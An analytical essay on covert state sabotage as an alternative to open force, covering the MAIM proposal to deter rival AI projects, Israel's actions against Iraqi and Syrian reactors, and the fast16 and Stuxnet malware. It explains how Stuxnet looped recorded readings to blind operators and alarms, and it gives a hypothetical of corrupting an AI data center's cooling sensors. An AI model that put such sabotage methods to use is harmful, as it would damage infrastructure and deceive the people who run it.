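# Covert sabotage as an alternative to open force against civilian programs, from Stuxnet to AI

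## The problem with threatening force against a civilian program

Covert sabotage is damage that a government does to another country's factories, laboratories, machines or computers while hiding its role. Its best-known peacetime targets have been the nuclear programs of Iraq and Iran, and its best-known instrument is Stuxnet, malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Since 2025, some American security writers have proposed that states threaten similar sabotage against one another's largest AI projects, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Governments that turn to sabotage usually fear what a program may make possible years from now more than what it is doing today, and they want to slow it without going to war.

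A civilian program can be entirely lawful even when it worries a neighboring country. Uranium enrichment, for example, raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Fuel for most power plants needs a few percent and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, so a government can train the engineers, build the plant and master the process under inspection without giving its neighbor a violation to cite.

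AI projects are even harder to classify as peaceful or threatening. Private companies run many of them, and the same data center can serve customers and carry out a training run, the long computation on many chips at once that produces an AI model. Rivals worry about the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines AGI as AI that reaches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. He acknowledges that it may arrive without any distinct, observable moment, and that a state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and power, which could sometimes be unworkable.

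### Why an open threat is hard to believe

Deterrence uses a threat to prevent an act, while compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in the 1960s, uses one to force a change. Threatening to bomb an enrichment plant if a state builds one is deterrence, and threatening to bomb an existing plant unless the state closes it is compellence. Complying is harder in the second case because the state has to publicly give up something it already has. Threats against civilian programs tend to shift from deterrence to compellence because, by the time a program alarms anyone, its facilities are already built and staffed. For either kind of threat to be credible, the target has to believe both that it will be attacked if it carries on and that it won't be if it complies.

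A rival may doubt that a government would carry out a threat to bomb a civilian program, because the rival can estimate for itself whether bombing would make sense. Suppose the government rates the harm from a hostile breakthrough at 100 and puts the chance that this program will lead to one at 5%. The expected harm of leaving the program alone is then 5 (0.05 × 100). Even if bombing would remove the danger completely, it makes sense only if the combined harm from the deaths, retaliation and blame would be less than 5. That harm would come at once, while the harm that bombing would avert is years away and may never come.

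Supporters of deterrence would dispute the numbers more than the reasoning. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. A state that rates its survival at 10,000 on the same scale would accept losses of up to 500 on a 5% chance. The case for deterrence therefore depends largely on whether a government would ever see a foreign data center as such a danger, and whether it could tell when the danger was imminent.

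Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, doubts both. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to come from a thousand small steps spread unevenly across fields, none of which would look like a reason for war. He sees no obvious threshold at which to attack, and he doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. He also thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He would not welcome the threat even if both sides believed it, because each would then watch the other with something close to paranoia and might strike on a misreading.

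Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment and report when it passes 20% or 60%. AI models have benchmark scores, but there is no agreed score at which a model becomes dangerous to a foreign power. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a better technical means of tracking progress toward AGI, which implies that its current means would not be enough to act on.

A state that falls behind also has milder options than war, and each makes its threat of war less believable. Wildeford gives the example of theft in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A trained model is a set of files, and he thinks China could very likely steal an American one if it wanted to.

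According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, most American and Chinese data centers will be in their home countries, which gives them some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". It also says that a large share of a country's economic activity could come to depend on a few dozen very large sites. A strike on one of those sites would cut off the businesses that relied on it, regardless of its effect on the AI project inside.

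In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They thought such a war was relatively more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. No such war has happened, so these judgments rest on hypothetical cases. If they are right, a threat to attack is more believable from the state already ahead, which would have the hardest time presenting an attack as self-defense.

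### Why it is easy to condemn

The United Nations Charter forbids both the threat and the use of force, with narrow exceptions such as self-defense against an armed attack, and research is not an armed attack. Most people would also see bombing as out of proportion, because it would kill technicians for running a computation.

The reaction to Stokes's report gives some idea of the political harm that threatening force can do. He had recommended an exercise to explore when and how the United States might intervene to stop a Chinese AGI. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, reports that at an online event on September 4, 2026, he discussed measures from diplomacy and cyber operations to physical strikes on Chinese data centers, and acknowledged that strikes could lead to all-out war between the two countries. A day later Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief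 of China's *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases in the Asia-Pacific and targets in the United States. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, called the idea extremely reckless because it risked war between two nuclear powers over data centers that might merely have some use for AGI. At the time, the two governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

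Hu was writing as a commentator and said he wanted to deter an attack, not start a war, so his words are weak evidence of what Beijing would do. They are better evidence of how little it takes to provoke a counter-threat, since Stokes was a think-tank analyst asking officials to prepare for a contingency.

A government that relies on deterrence cannot avoid this problem by making its threats privately. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, supporters of MAIM wrote that the United States "must make clear" that a destabilizing AI project by a rival will provoke retaliation. Their reasoning is sound up to a point, since a threat cannot deter a target that has not heard it. But a threat that a whole industry must hear will also reach the newspapers.

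### The case for sabotage

Sabotage can damage a program without a prior threat. Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, define it as "the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within". Friction means the ordinary problems of any organization, such as faulty parts and workplace disputes, which the saboteur adds to. The methods can be mild. A field manual of the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency of the Second World War, included misfiling important documents and following every regulation to the letter. Sabotage can also include arson and assassination.

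A supporter would first argue that sabotage is proportionate, because it answers a computation by spoiling the computation. It can make parts fail early or software return wrong results, delaying the program by some months without anyone having to die. This argument covers only sabotage of that kind, not car bombs. Complex programs can also be disrupted at many points. As Rovner and colleagues point out, a new nuclear program needs money, expertise, fissile material and highly specialized components, many of them from foreign suppliers, and it needs officials and researchers who can work together for years. Most countries that started such a program never built a weapon. Where failure is already common, a little more disruption might have a large effect.

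Covert sabotage also spares the other government from having to respond publicly. Its citizens and allies expect a response to an air raid, and a leader who gives none looks weak, but they don't expect one after a run of equipment failures. Even a government that knows it was sabotaged may prefer to keep quiet. Rovner and colleagues suggest several reasons: silence can give it time to rebuild defenses without alerting the saboteur, lets it study the saboteur's methods, and spares its leaders public pressure to act when they would rather not.

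Stokes considers the same possibility for AI, writing that "cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). The "might" matters, since Stokes describes his method as informed speculation.

Rovner and colleagues point out that a covert operation has to stay small to keep its sponsor hidden, and that a small operation seldom harms the victim enough to make it change course. They conclude that sabotage has limited value by itself and is more useful when it clears the way for other tools, such as sanctions or diplomacy.

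### Four degrees of exposure

Intelligence scholars distinguish between "clandestine" and "covert" operations, though everyday English treats the words as synonyms. A clandestine operation is meant to go unnoticed by the victim. In a covert operation, the victim may see the effects, but the sponsor hides its role or does not acknowledge it. Sabotage usually has elements of both, because the intruder must get in unseen but the operators then see a machine break down. Sabotage need not be covert, since a state can damage a rival's equipment and then publicly take credit.

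Sabotage can vary widely in how much the victim knows and how much the sponsor admits. In a hypothetical case, a company in the country of Southland is training a large AI model. Agents of Northland, a rival, alter the software that controls the cooling in the company's data center so that the sensors read a few degrees too low. The chips run hot and fail early, and a training run that should have taken three months takes five.

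If the attack goes unnoticed, the company blames a bad batch of chips and orders more. Southland has no reason to retaliate, but it also doesn't know that Northland objects to the project, so it carries on once the new chips arrive.

Suppose instead that an engineer finds the altered software. The attack is now noticed but unattributed, and Northland is one suspect along with a competitor, a criminal gang and an employee with a grudge. The company halts the run, audits every system and starts to distrust its own staff, which may cost it more than the chips did. People can also blame the wrong party, or suspect sabotage where there was none. Rovner and colleagues recount that after a derailment killed 151 people in India in 2016, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed by Pakistan; forensic reports later ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track.

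The attack becomes attributed but unacknowledged when Southland's intelligence service traces the software to Northland, and Northland denies everything or stays silent. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Southland may keep the result among a few officials or announce it at a press conference, which puts far more pressure on its leaders to respond. Deniability is the sponsor's ability to disclaim the act, and it is plausible if observers might believe the denial. Even an implausible denial, one that observers do not believe, is useful because Northland has shown what it can do, and Southland can pretend to accept the denial if it does not want a fight.

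Finally, Northland's defense minister may say that her government carried out the attack and will do it again unless the company abandons the model. The damage to the cooling system is the same as before, but Southland's leaders now face an open compellent threat, which they must answer or give way to in public. Sabotage was supposed to avoid this kind of public challenge. The threat is still easier to believe than a threat of an air raid, because the sabotage does less harm.

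Northland controls only part of this. It can work carefully and decide whether to confess, but much depends on how alert Southland's engineers are and how good its spies are, and a leak may expose the whole operation years later. Rovner and colleagues warn against assuming that every exposed operation was meant to send a message, since some saboteurs are careless.

### Four questions

Whether sabotage offers a way out of the mismatch between threat and provocation depends on four things.

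- Does sabotage delay the program? Southland can buy new chips, and a company that has found one intruder will look harder for the next.
- Does it avoid escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, such as a step from sabotage to air strikes? Southland's silence may mean that it has let the matter drop, or that it is preparing an attack of its own.
- Can it support a threat? Northland wants the project to stop, and Southland cannot give in to a demand from a sponsor it has not identified.
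- What does it do to norms, the shared expectations about what states may do? Northland has data centers too, and its own engineers and companies rely on other governments to leave them alone.

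## Sabotage and silence before Stuxnet: Iraq and Syria, 1979 to 2007

Before Stuxnet, Israel attacked reactor projects in Iraq and Syria. It apparently began with covert sabotage in Iraq. It then bombed the Iraqi reactor openly in 1981, but when it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, it said nothing. The two air raids are worth comparing because they differed in this way even though the attacker, the weapon and the kind of target were nearly the same.

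### Hidden attacks on Iraq's suppliers

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, and a much smaller one. Reactors offer a route to a bomb besides enrichment, because some of the uranium in a running reactor turns into plutonium. According to Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Iraq had first asked for a model that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France did not supply it. Osirak was a much poorer source of plutonium. It was also lawful, since Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and French technicians and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, would watch the reactor. But Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, had publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

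Israel first tried diplomacy. Ford, in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, lists about a dozen approaches to France between 1975 and 1981. In one, Israel's ambassador asked France to supply Iraq with a low-enriched fuel that would be useless in a bomb. France replied that the fuel was untested and that Iraq had bought something else.

In early April 1979, intruders entered a plant at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, and blew up the reactor cores awaiting shipment there. A "French Ecological Group" claimed responsibility, but the police never caught anyone. A few days later, NZPA-Reuter's *‘Foreign agents’ blew up N-gear* reported that the town's mayor blamed foreign agents. French officials suspected the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

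Sources disagree about how far the explosion set Iraq back. Time's *Attack* puts the delay in delivery at two years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* puts the setback to the project at six months. The smaller reactor was running by February 1980, ten months after the explosion, which favors the lower figure. The larger one was still not running in June 1981, but the sabotage does not explain the whole delay, because Iraq was by then at war with Iran, whose aircraft had struck the site in September 1980. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that the saboteurs failed to destroy the core, which would have delayed the reactor by years.

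In June 1980 someone killed Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear engineer working for Iraq, in his Paris hotel room. El-Mashad had come to oversee the first delivery of nuclear material. The press immediately blamed the Mossad, though Ford writes that the French authorities were unconvinced. That August, three bombs exploded at SNIA Techint, an Italian company that was making laboratory equipment for the Iraqi project. Jordan and Whitlark's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, which summarizes their data on nearly 100 such cases, describes the bombing as an alleged Mossad warning to Europeans. Scientists and technicians also received threatening letters from a "Committee to Safeguard the Islamic Revolution", a name that suggested a link to Iran.

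None of this stopped the project. France still delivered the reactor, and other engineers carried on the work. Rovner and colleagues observe that states can replace faulty parts and find other suppliers. Iraq's supplier was willing to repair the damage.

Anonymity does not explain the failure either. Unlike the imaginary Southland, France knew what its likely attacker wanted, because Israeli diplomats had been explaining it for years. By July 1980, Iraq's ambassador in Paris was publicly accusing Israel of planning a strike. Both governments understood the demand and continued with the contract.

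### Why Israel turned to open force

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, wanted to destroy Osirak before it started up, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. Amos Yadlin explains the resulting dilemma in *The Begin Doctrine*, an essay for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. A reactor is easiest to attack early, when an attack has the least legitimacy, and by the time the danger is clear it is too late to bomb. Sabotage could delay the startup by some months, but Begin would then face the same choice.

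Begin put the case for a raid to his security cabinet in October 1980. His deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence doubted that Iraq could build a weapon, and they warned of the political cost. Begin answered that there would not be another Holocaust in that century, and he prevailed. On June 7, 1981, eight F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician.

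Israel could have kept quiet about this raid too. Yadlin, who flew in it, writes that the government had decided not to take responsibility, but that Begin claimed the attack anyway, apparently because an election was about three weeks away.

The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487, which called it a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, based on declassified documents, shows that the lack of sanctions suited Washington. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, had proposed condemning Israel harshly but not punishing it. The United States suspended deliveries of further jets because Israel had agreed to use them only in self-defense, but within about a week officials had decided to treat the matter as political rather than legal.

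Israel's attack on a reactor under IAEA inspection led to a longer dispute at the agency. Israel accused the IAEA of having failed in Iraq, while agency officials campaigned against Israel. In September 1982 the United States, the agency's most powerful backer, walked out after a vote to reject Israel's credentials, and it did not fully return until the following February.

### What Iraq did next

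Saddam had wanted a bomb for years but had not organized a serious effort to build one. The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists after 2003, found that the program was in a state of "drift" just before the raid. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Even so, and despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

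According to Reiter, in September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a tenfold increase, so the exact figures are uncertain. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

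Others argue that the raid caused a vital delay in Iraq's nuclear program. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council member, wrote that it kept Saddam from having a bomb during either the Iran-Iraq War or the 1991 Gulf War. The analyst Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, which it never mastered. Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the harder route gives his argument some support.

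The dispute depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Reiter collects estimates of about 1 kilogram a year from the CIA, 2 from the Iraqis, 4 from the French and 8 from the Israelis. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed about five years to make enough for its first bomb by the CIA's estimate and less than one year by Israel's, provided nobody noticed. But Reiter reports that diverting enough for one weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. France could have responded by cutting off the fuel. Daragahi (2021), in *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear ambitions*, describes documents revealing secret French plans to keep Iraq from getting the bomb.

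On this evidence, the raid removed a slow and closely watched route to a bomb, and Iraq replaced it with one nobody was watching. The claim that the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer is harder to support. Saddam might have started a secret program anyway once he was disappointed with Osirak, and Reiter claims only that, without the raid, he would probably have started it later.

Iraq never finished its bomb, largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Ramberg concludes from this that the longer an interruption lasts, the better the chance that some other event will end the program. Delay has this benefit whether it comes from bombs or sabotage, but an attacker can't plan on its enemy making a mistake as large as invading Kuwait.

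### Al-Kibar and the decision to say nothing

In 2006 the Mossad obtained about ten photographs from inside an isolated building in the Syrian desert, near the Euphrates. They showed North Korean workers and what looked like a copy of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, according to Ynetnews' *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* estimates that the building, known as al-Kibar, could have produced enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Syria was obliged to declare the building to the IAEA but had not done so.

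Ehud Olmert, then Israel's prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb what Israel believed was a nuclear reactor in Syria. The CIA agreed that it was a reactor but had found no other parts of a weapons program, and Bush preferred to go to the UN Security Council. The Israelis thought that diplomacy would only warn Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, who might surround the site with anti-aircraft weapons or put a kindergarten nearby. So Israel, which wanted the reactor destroyed, made no threat or demand that Assad could have complied with.

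Israel had much more reason to fear retaliation from Syria in 2007 than from Iraq in 1981. Iraq was fighting Iran, did not border Israel and had no missiles that could reach it, while Syria shared a border with Israel and had both missiles and chemical weapons. Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence, Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018) reports that the Israeli military expected Assad to fire missiles at large cities and prepared for war.

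Israeli officials reasoned that Assad would want to keep the strike secret, because admitting that Israel had destroyed a reactor would reveal that he had hidden it from inspectors and make him look weak for losing it. He could keep it secret only if Israel did not boast about it. The security services therefore favored what they called a "low-signature" operation, a small strike with no announcement afterward. Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, later wrote that silence had given Assad "room for denial".

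Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of September 5, 2007. Syria's news agency reported that Israeli planes had entered the country's airspace, dropped munitions on empty desert and fled. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that the planes had hit an unused military building, and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate. Syria had still not retaliated when Israel publicly confirmed the raid in March 2018. Olmert had privately told Bush about it by telephone after the planes returned, and later flew to Moscow to brief Vladimir Putin.

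Assad behaved much as the Israelis say they had predicted, which is the best evidence that the policy worked. However, the account of his motives comes from the officials who planned the raid, and they had reason to present it as a success. The raid also did not stay secret. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, mentioned it on television, and in April 2008 American intelligence officials briefed Congress on the reactor. Syria still did not retaliate. Israel's refusal to confirm the raid may have made it easier for Assad to hold back even after everyone knew, or he may never have been willing to fight a stronger enemy over a reactor he denied having. One case is not enough to show whether silence prevented retaliation, but it had very few drawbacks for Israel and was meant to reduce the risk of war.

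### A known attack that nobody claimed

The raid on al-Kibar was covert only in that Israel did not acknowledge it. An airstrike could not easily be mistaken for an equipment failure, and Syria named Israel the next day. The saboteurs at La Seyne hid their identity, so the French police had to guess who had caused the explosion.

Assad disputed what Israel had hit, but never that Israel was responsible. The two governments were keeping different secrets, and each found the other's convenient. The political scientist Austin Carson has made this pattern part of a general theory of secrecy and escalation. Al-Kibar is therefore evidence that a government may let a known attack pass if the attacker does not gloat. It is much weaker evidence of how a government would react on discovering that someone had been secretly damaging its machines for years.

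The secrecy of the target also made silence unusually easy. Ben Menachem points out in *Assad's Deafening Silence on That Nuclear Reactor* that Assad had concealed the project even from most of his senior commanders. Ordinary Syrians therefore did not know they had lost anything and had no reason to demand revenge. Osirak had also been a single unfinished reactor, but it was built under a public contract with foreign staff, and Iraq could present itself to the Security Council as the victim of an attack on a lawful program. Syria could not complain in the same way without explaining what the building was for.

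Al-Kibar was not yet running, so bombing it released no cloud of radioactive material for neighboring countries to detect. It was also the only reactor, so one strike was enough. Ramberg notes that a strike can end a program when the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild, and Syria did not rebuild. Had Israel needed to strike every few months, Assad could not have kept claiming for long that the targets were empty buildings.

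Iran's program offered no such target. It relied on centrifuges, which Yadlin says a state can disperse, conceal and protect more effectively than a reactor. By 2007, IAEA inspectors had also been visiting the enrichment plant at Natanz for four years.

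## Attacks disguised as malfunction: fast16 and Stuxnet, 2005 to 2010

Iran's centrifuges were harder to bomb than a reactor, but computers controlled them, and Iran's scientists relied on computers for their calculations. Around 2005, programmers were secretly preparing two pieces of malware, fast16 and Stuxnet, that could exploit this reliance on computers. The victims of the explosion at La Seyne and the raid on al-Kibar knew at once that someone had attacked them. Fast16 and Stuxnet, by contrast, were meant to look like bad engineering, so that the victim might spend months looking for the wrong fault.

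### Fast16 and the falsified simulations

The first public trace of fast16 was its name, which appeared in files stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published in April 2017 by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. One file listed software that NSA operators might find on a computer they had broken into, to help them tell friendly malware from a rival's. The note beside fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". That October someone uploaded a copy of the malware to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs, and almost none of them flagged it.

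Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, found the copy in 2019 but could not work out what it did. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, he and his colleague Vitaly Kamluk deciphered it with the help of AI after years of trying. They published their results in April 2026, more than twenty years after the attackers built the malware.

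SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) dates the malware's main components to July and August 2005. Fast16 altered certain programs as the computer loaded them, so that they ran normally but gave wrong results. The researchers searched a large collection of software from the period for programs that fast16 could have altered. Their best matches included LS-DYNA, which engineers use to simulate car crashes. LS-DYNA began in the 1970s at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and can also model how explosives compress the core of a warhead.

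In May 2026 the security company Symantec, whose researchers had helped decipher Stuxnet, worked out what the altered calculations were for. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and identified a second, a similar program called AUTODYN. The malware did not affect simulated crash tests. It acted only during simulations of high explosives, and only after the compressed material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19. Symantec says it can reach 30 only in an implosion weapon, where explosives squeeze a uranium core until a chain reaction begins. An earlier independent analysis, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), had found the number 19 among the malware's settings but could not determine what it measured.

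Above that density, fast16 lowered the pressure the program calculated. In the LS-DYNA version, the reduction grew linearly from zero at 30 grams to 99% at 60 grams, so the pressure would be about 3% too low at 31 grams and about 10% too low at 33 grams. Some AUTODYN versions increased the reduction faster. One reached 90% by 40 grams, which makes the error at 33 grams about 27%. A simulation would look normal until the point its users cared about most, then become gradually less accurate.

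An engineer who distrusts a result would normally repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 copied itself to other computers on the same local network, so they would produce the same error. It did not spread outside the network, where strangers might have found it, and it would not install itself on a computer that had any of 18 security products.

A computer at another site would have given the right answer, and a physical experiment might have too. But David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Zero Day that he believes Iran's weapons research was by then continuing on a small scale and only on computers. If he is right, Iran's engineers had no recent explosive tests to compare with their simulations.

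Fast16 contained separate alterations for up to ten builds of the simulation software. Symantec takes this as a sign that the operation lasted for years and that the attackers kept up with their victims' updates. At least once, the attackers seem to have added alterations for an older build after those for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had noticed odd results, blamed the new software and gone back to the old, and the attackers found out and followed them. That would require a steady supply of information from inside the project. The evidence for this order is slight, and Symantec calls it anecdotal, since researchers have only one copy of fast16 and have to guess the order from the way its parts are arranged.

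### What remains uncertain about fast16

No government has admitted to making fast16. In its note, the NSA told operators to ignore the malware, which suggests that the agency or an ally made it. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) judged it "probably US in origin". Zetter also considers Israel or another American ally possible.

The target was probably Iran. Albright bases this on the date, the focus on uranium and the access the attackers needed. He also says academic publications show that both simulation programs were in use in Iran at the time. Zero Day describes nuclear experts as certain, but Albright himself says he cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Much of the public case depends on his judgment, because Symantec also drew on his institute's expertise for its analysis.

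It is also unclear how much weapons research Iran was doing in 2005. American intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003. Israeli and German intelligence agreed about the halt but believed Iran had restarted the program in 2005. Fast16 may therefore have attacked an active program or the work of a few remaining researchers.

In either case the work was not civilian. LS-DYNA is a commercial product, but a power company has no use for a simulated nuclear detonation. The nuclear agreement Iran signed in 2015 specifically prohibited computer models of nuclear explosive devices (Institute for Science and International Security, 2024). Fast16 is the closest known precedent for sabotaging a computing project, because it corrupted a calculation rather than a machine, but it is a poor precedent for attacking a lawful project.

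Analysts disagree about what the engineers saw. In Zetter's account, the simulations falsely showed pressure too low to set off a chain reaction, so the engineers kept changing a design that may have been sound. Albright thinks an error of 1% to 5% would not have looked suspicious and would have led to wasted time, frustration and quarrels. He doubts the false figures ever caused a real accident. Before Symantec had identified the uranium simulations, Reversemode guessed that the malware made a material look stronger than it was so that the real object would fail.

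Symantec leaves the matter open, and its own test does not fit the idea of false failures very well. When its researchers ran an altered simulation, the material compressed more than it should have. Pressure resists compression, so if the program calculates too little pressure, the simulated uranium compresses too easily. The engineers could then have seen a pressure that was too low alongside a density that was too high, and an expert might have noticed the mismatch. The apparent return to an older build also counts against the idea, because it suggests that the engineers suspected the software rather than their design.

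Any of these effects could have slowed the work, but nobody has measured a delay, and nobody outside the project knows whether the victims ever found the malware.

In Zetter's chronology, someone registered the internet addresses for controlling Stuxnet in November 2005, less than three months after the date on fast16. SentinelLABS writes that fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, but that is true only if one counts to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. If the United States or Israel was behind both, they were probably parts of one campaign, with fast16 aimed at designing a bomb and Stuxnet at producing its fuel.

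### Stuxnet as an alternative to an air strike

In August 2005 Iran's talks with European governments broke down, and Iran announced that it would resume the uranium enrichment it had suspended the year before. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) describes the choice President George W. Bush then faced, drawing on accounts by the journalists Fred Kaplan and David Sanger. Vice President Dick Cheney favored air strikes. Robert Gates, who became defense secretary in 2006, argued against a war with a third Muslim country while the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Bush wanted an option between bombing Iran and doing nothing.

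Stuxnet was that third option. Its developers ran a test in the United States in early 2006, and Bush authorized the operation after seeing the results. According to journalists who spoke to participants, the United States and Israel ran it together under the code name Olympic Games. Neither government has officially acknowledged it.

The operation was meant to slow Iran's enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. One participant told the *Washington Post* that "the idea was to string it out as long as possible", because destroying everything at once would not look like incompetence. Another told Sanger that the failures were supposed to make the Iranians feel stupid.

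President Barack Obama, who inherited the operation in 2009, sped it up. According to Sanger, he told aides that if it failed there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, because Israel might bomb Iran and start a war that could spread through the region. Covert sabotage can reassure an impatient ally while staying hidden from its target. Israel was a partner in the operation, so it could see that something was being done about Natanz even if, as intended, Iran did not detect the sabotage.

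It is harder to say whether the sabotage did reassure Israel. Israel did not openly attack Iran's nuclear sites until June 2025, but it had other reasons to wait, including American opposition to a strike and, later, the 2015 nuclear agreement. Sanger's reporting is good evidence of Obama's fears, but weaker on what Israel would have done.

### How Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tall, thin rotor so fast that the slightly heavier isotope collects near the wall. Enrichment takes thousands of these machines, which Iran linked in groups of 164 called cascades. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, was an obsolete European design it got through the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan. *To kill a centrifuge*, a study by the German control-systems expert Ralph Langner, explains that Iran never got the IR-1 to run reliably but could build new ones faster than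 the old ones broke.

Iran made up for the breakages with an unusual protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others, and technicians replaced it while the rest of the cascade kept running. Control-room screens showed each disconnected centrifuge as a grey dot among green ones. Grey dots were so ordinary that Iran let them appear in official press photographs in 2008. Because operators expected centrifuges to fail, sabotage could easily pass for malfunction.

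The first known version of Stuxnet attacked the system that protected the centrifuges at Natanz. A mole recruited by the Dutch installed it there in the fall of 2007, according to Zero Day. It took over the industrial computers that controlled the valves and closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out. The rising pressure strained the rotors.

Stuxnet hid its attacks from the operators by recording 21 seconds of normal readings before each one and playing them to the control room in a loop until the attack ended. The automatic alarms received the same false readings. This made failing machines look healthy, whereas fast16 interfered with the results of a design that may have been working.

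Langner calculates that the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid. Instead, the malware monitored the machines and stopped before that happened. He concludes that it was meant to wear out the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks later, when nobody would connect the failures with earlier events in the control system. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) adds that this version closed valves in only 6 of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant. The institute could not establish why, but notes that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

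In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, changing the speed of the rotors. The wall of an IR-1 rotor normally moves at up to 334 meters per second, and the rotor is likely to fly apart at 440 to 450. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that Stuxnet commanded a speed of 443. It did this for 15 minutes, then let the plant run normally for about 27 days. It then commanded the rotors to slow almost to a stop for 50 minutes, waited another 27 days and repeated the cycle. It also disabled the warnings that would have alerted operators to the changes. The rotors may not have had time to reach these extremes, and other safety systems may have saved some of them.

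Langner found the new version much less stealthy than the old one. He speculates that its makers had become more interested in trying out a new kind of weapon than in staying hidden. He also offers more ordinary explanations, such as that the first version had achieved nothing. Iran had changed the number of centrifuges in its cascades, which would have been enough to disable the first version. This explanation is more likely, because the change to the cascades is known to have happened, while the change in the attackers' priorities is a guess.

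The disguise seems to have worked for a time. Vićić and colleagues, citing Sanger, write that Iranian officials blamed one another, shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired scientists. These losses came from Iran's reaction to the breakages, so a count of broken machines would not include them.

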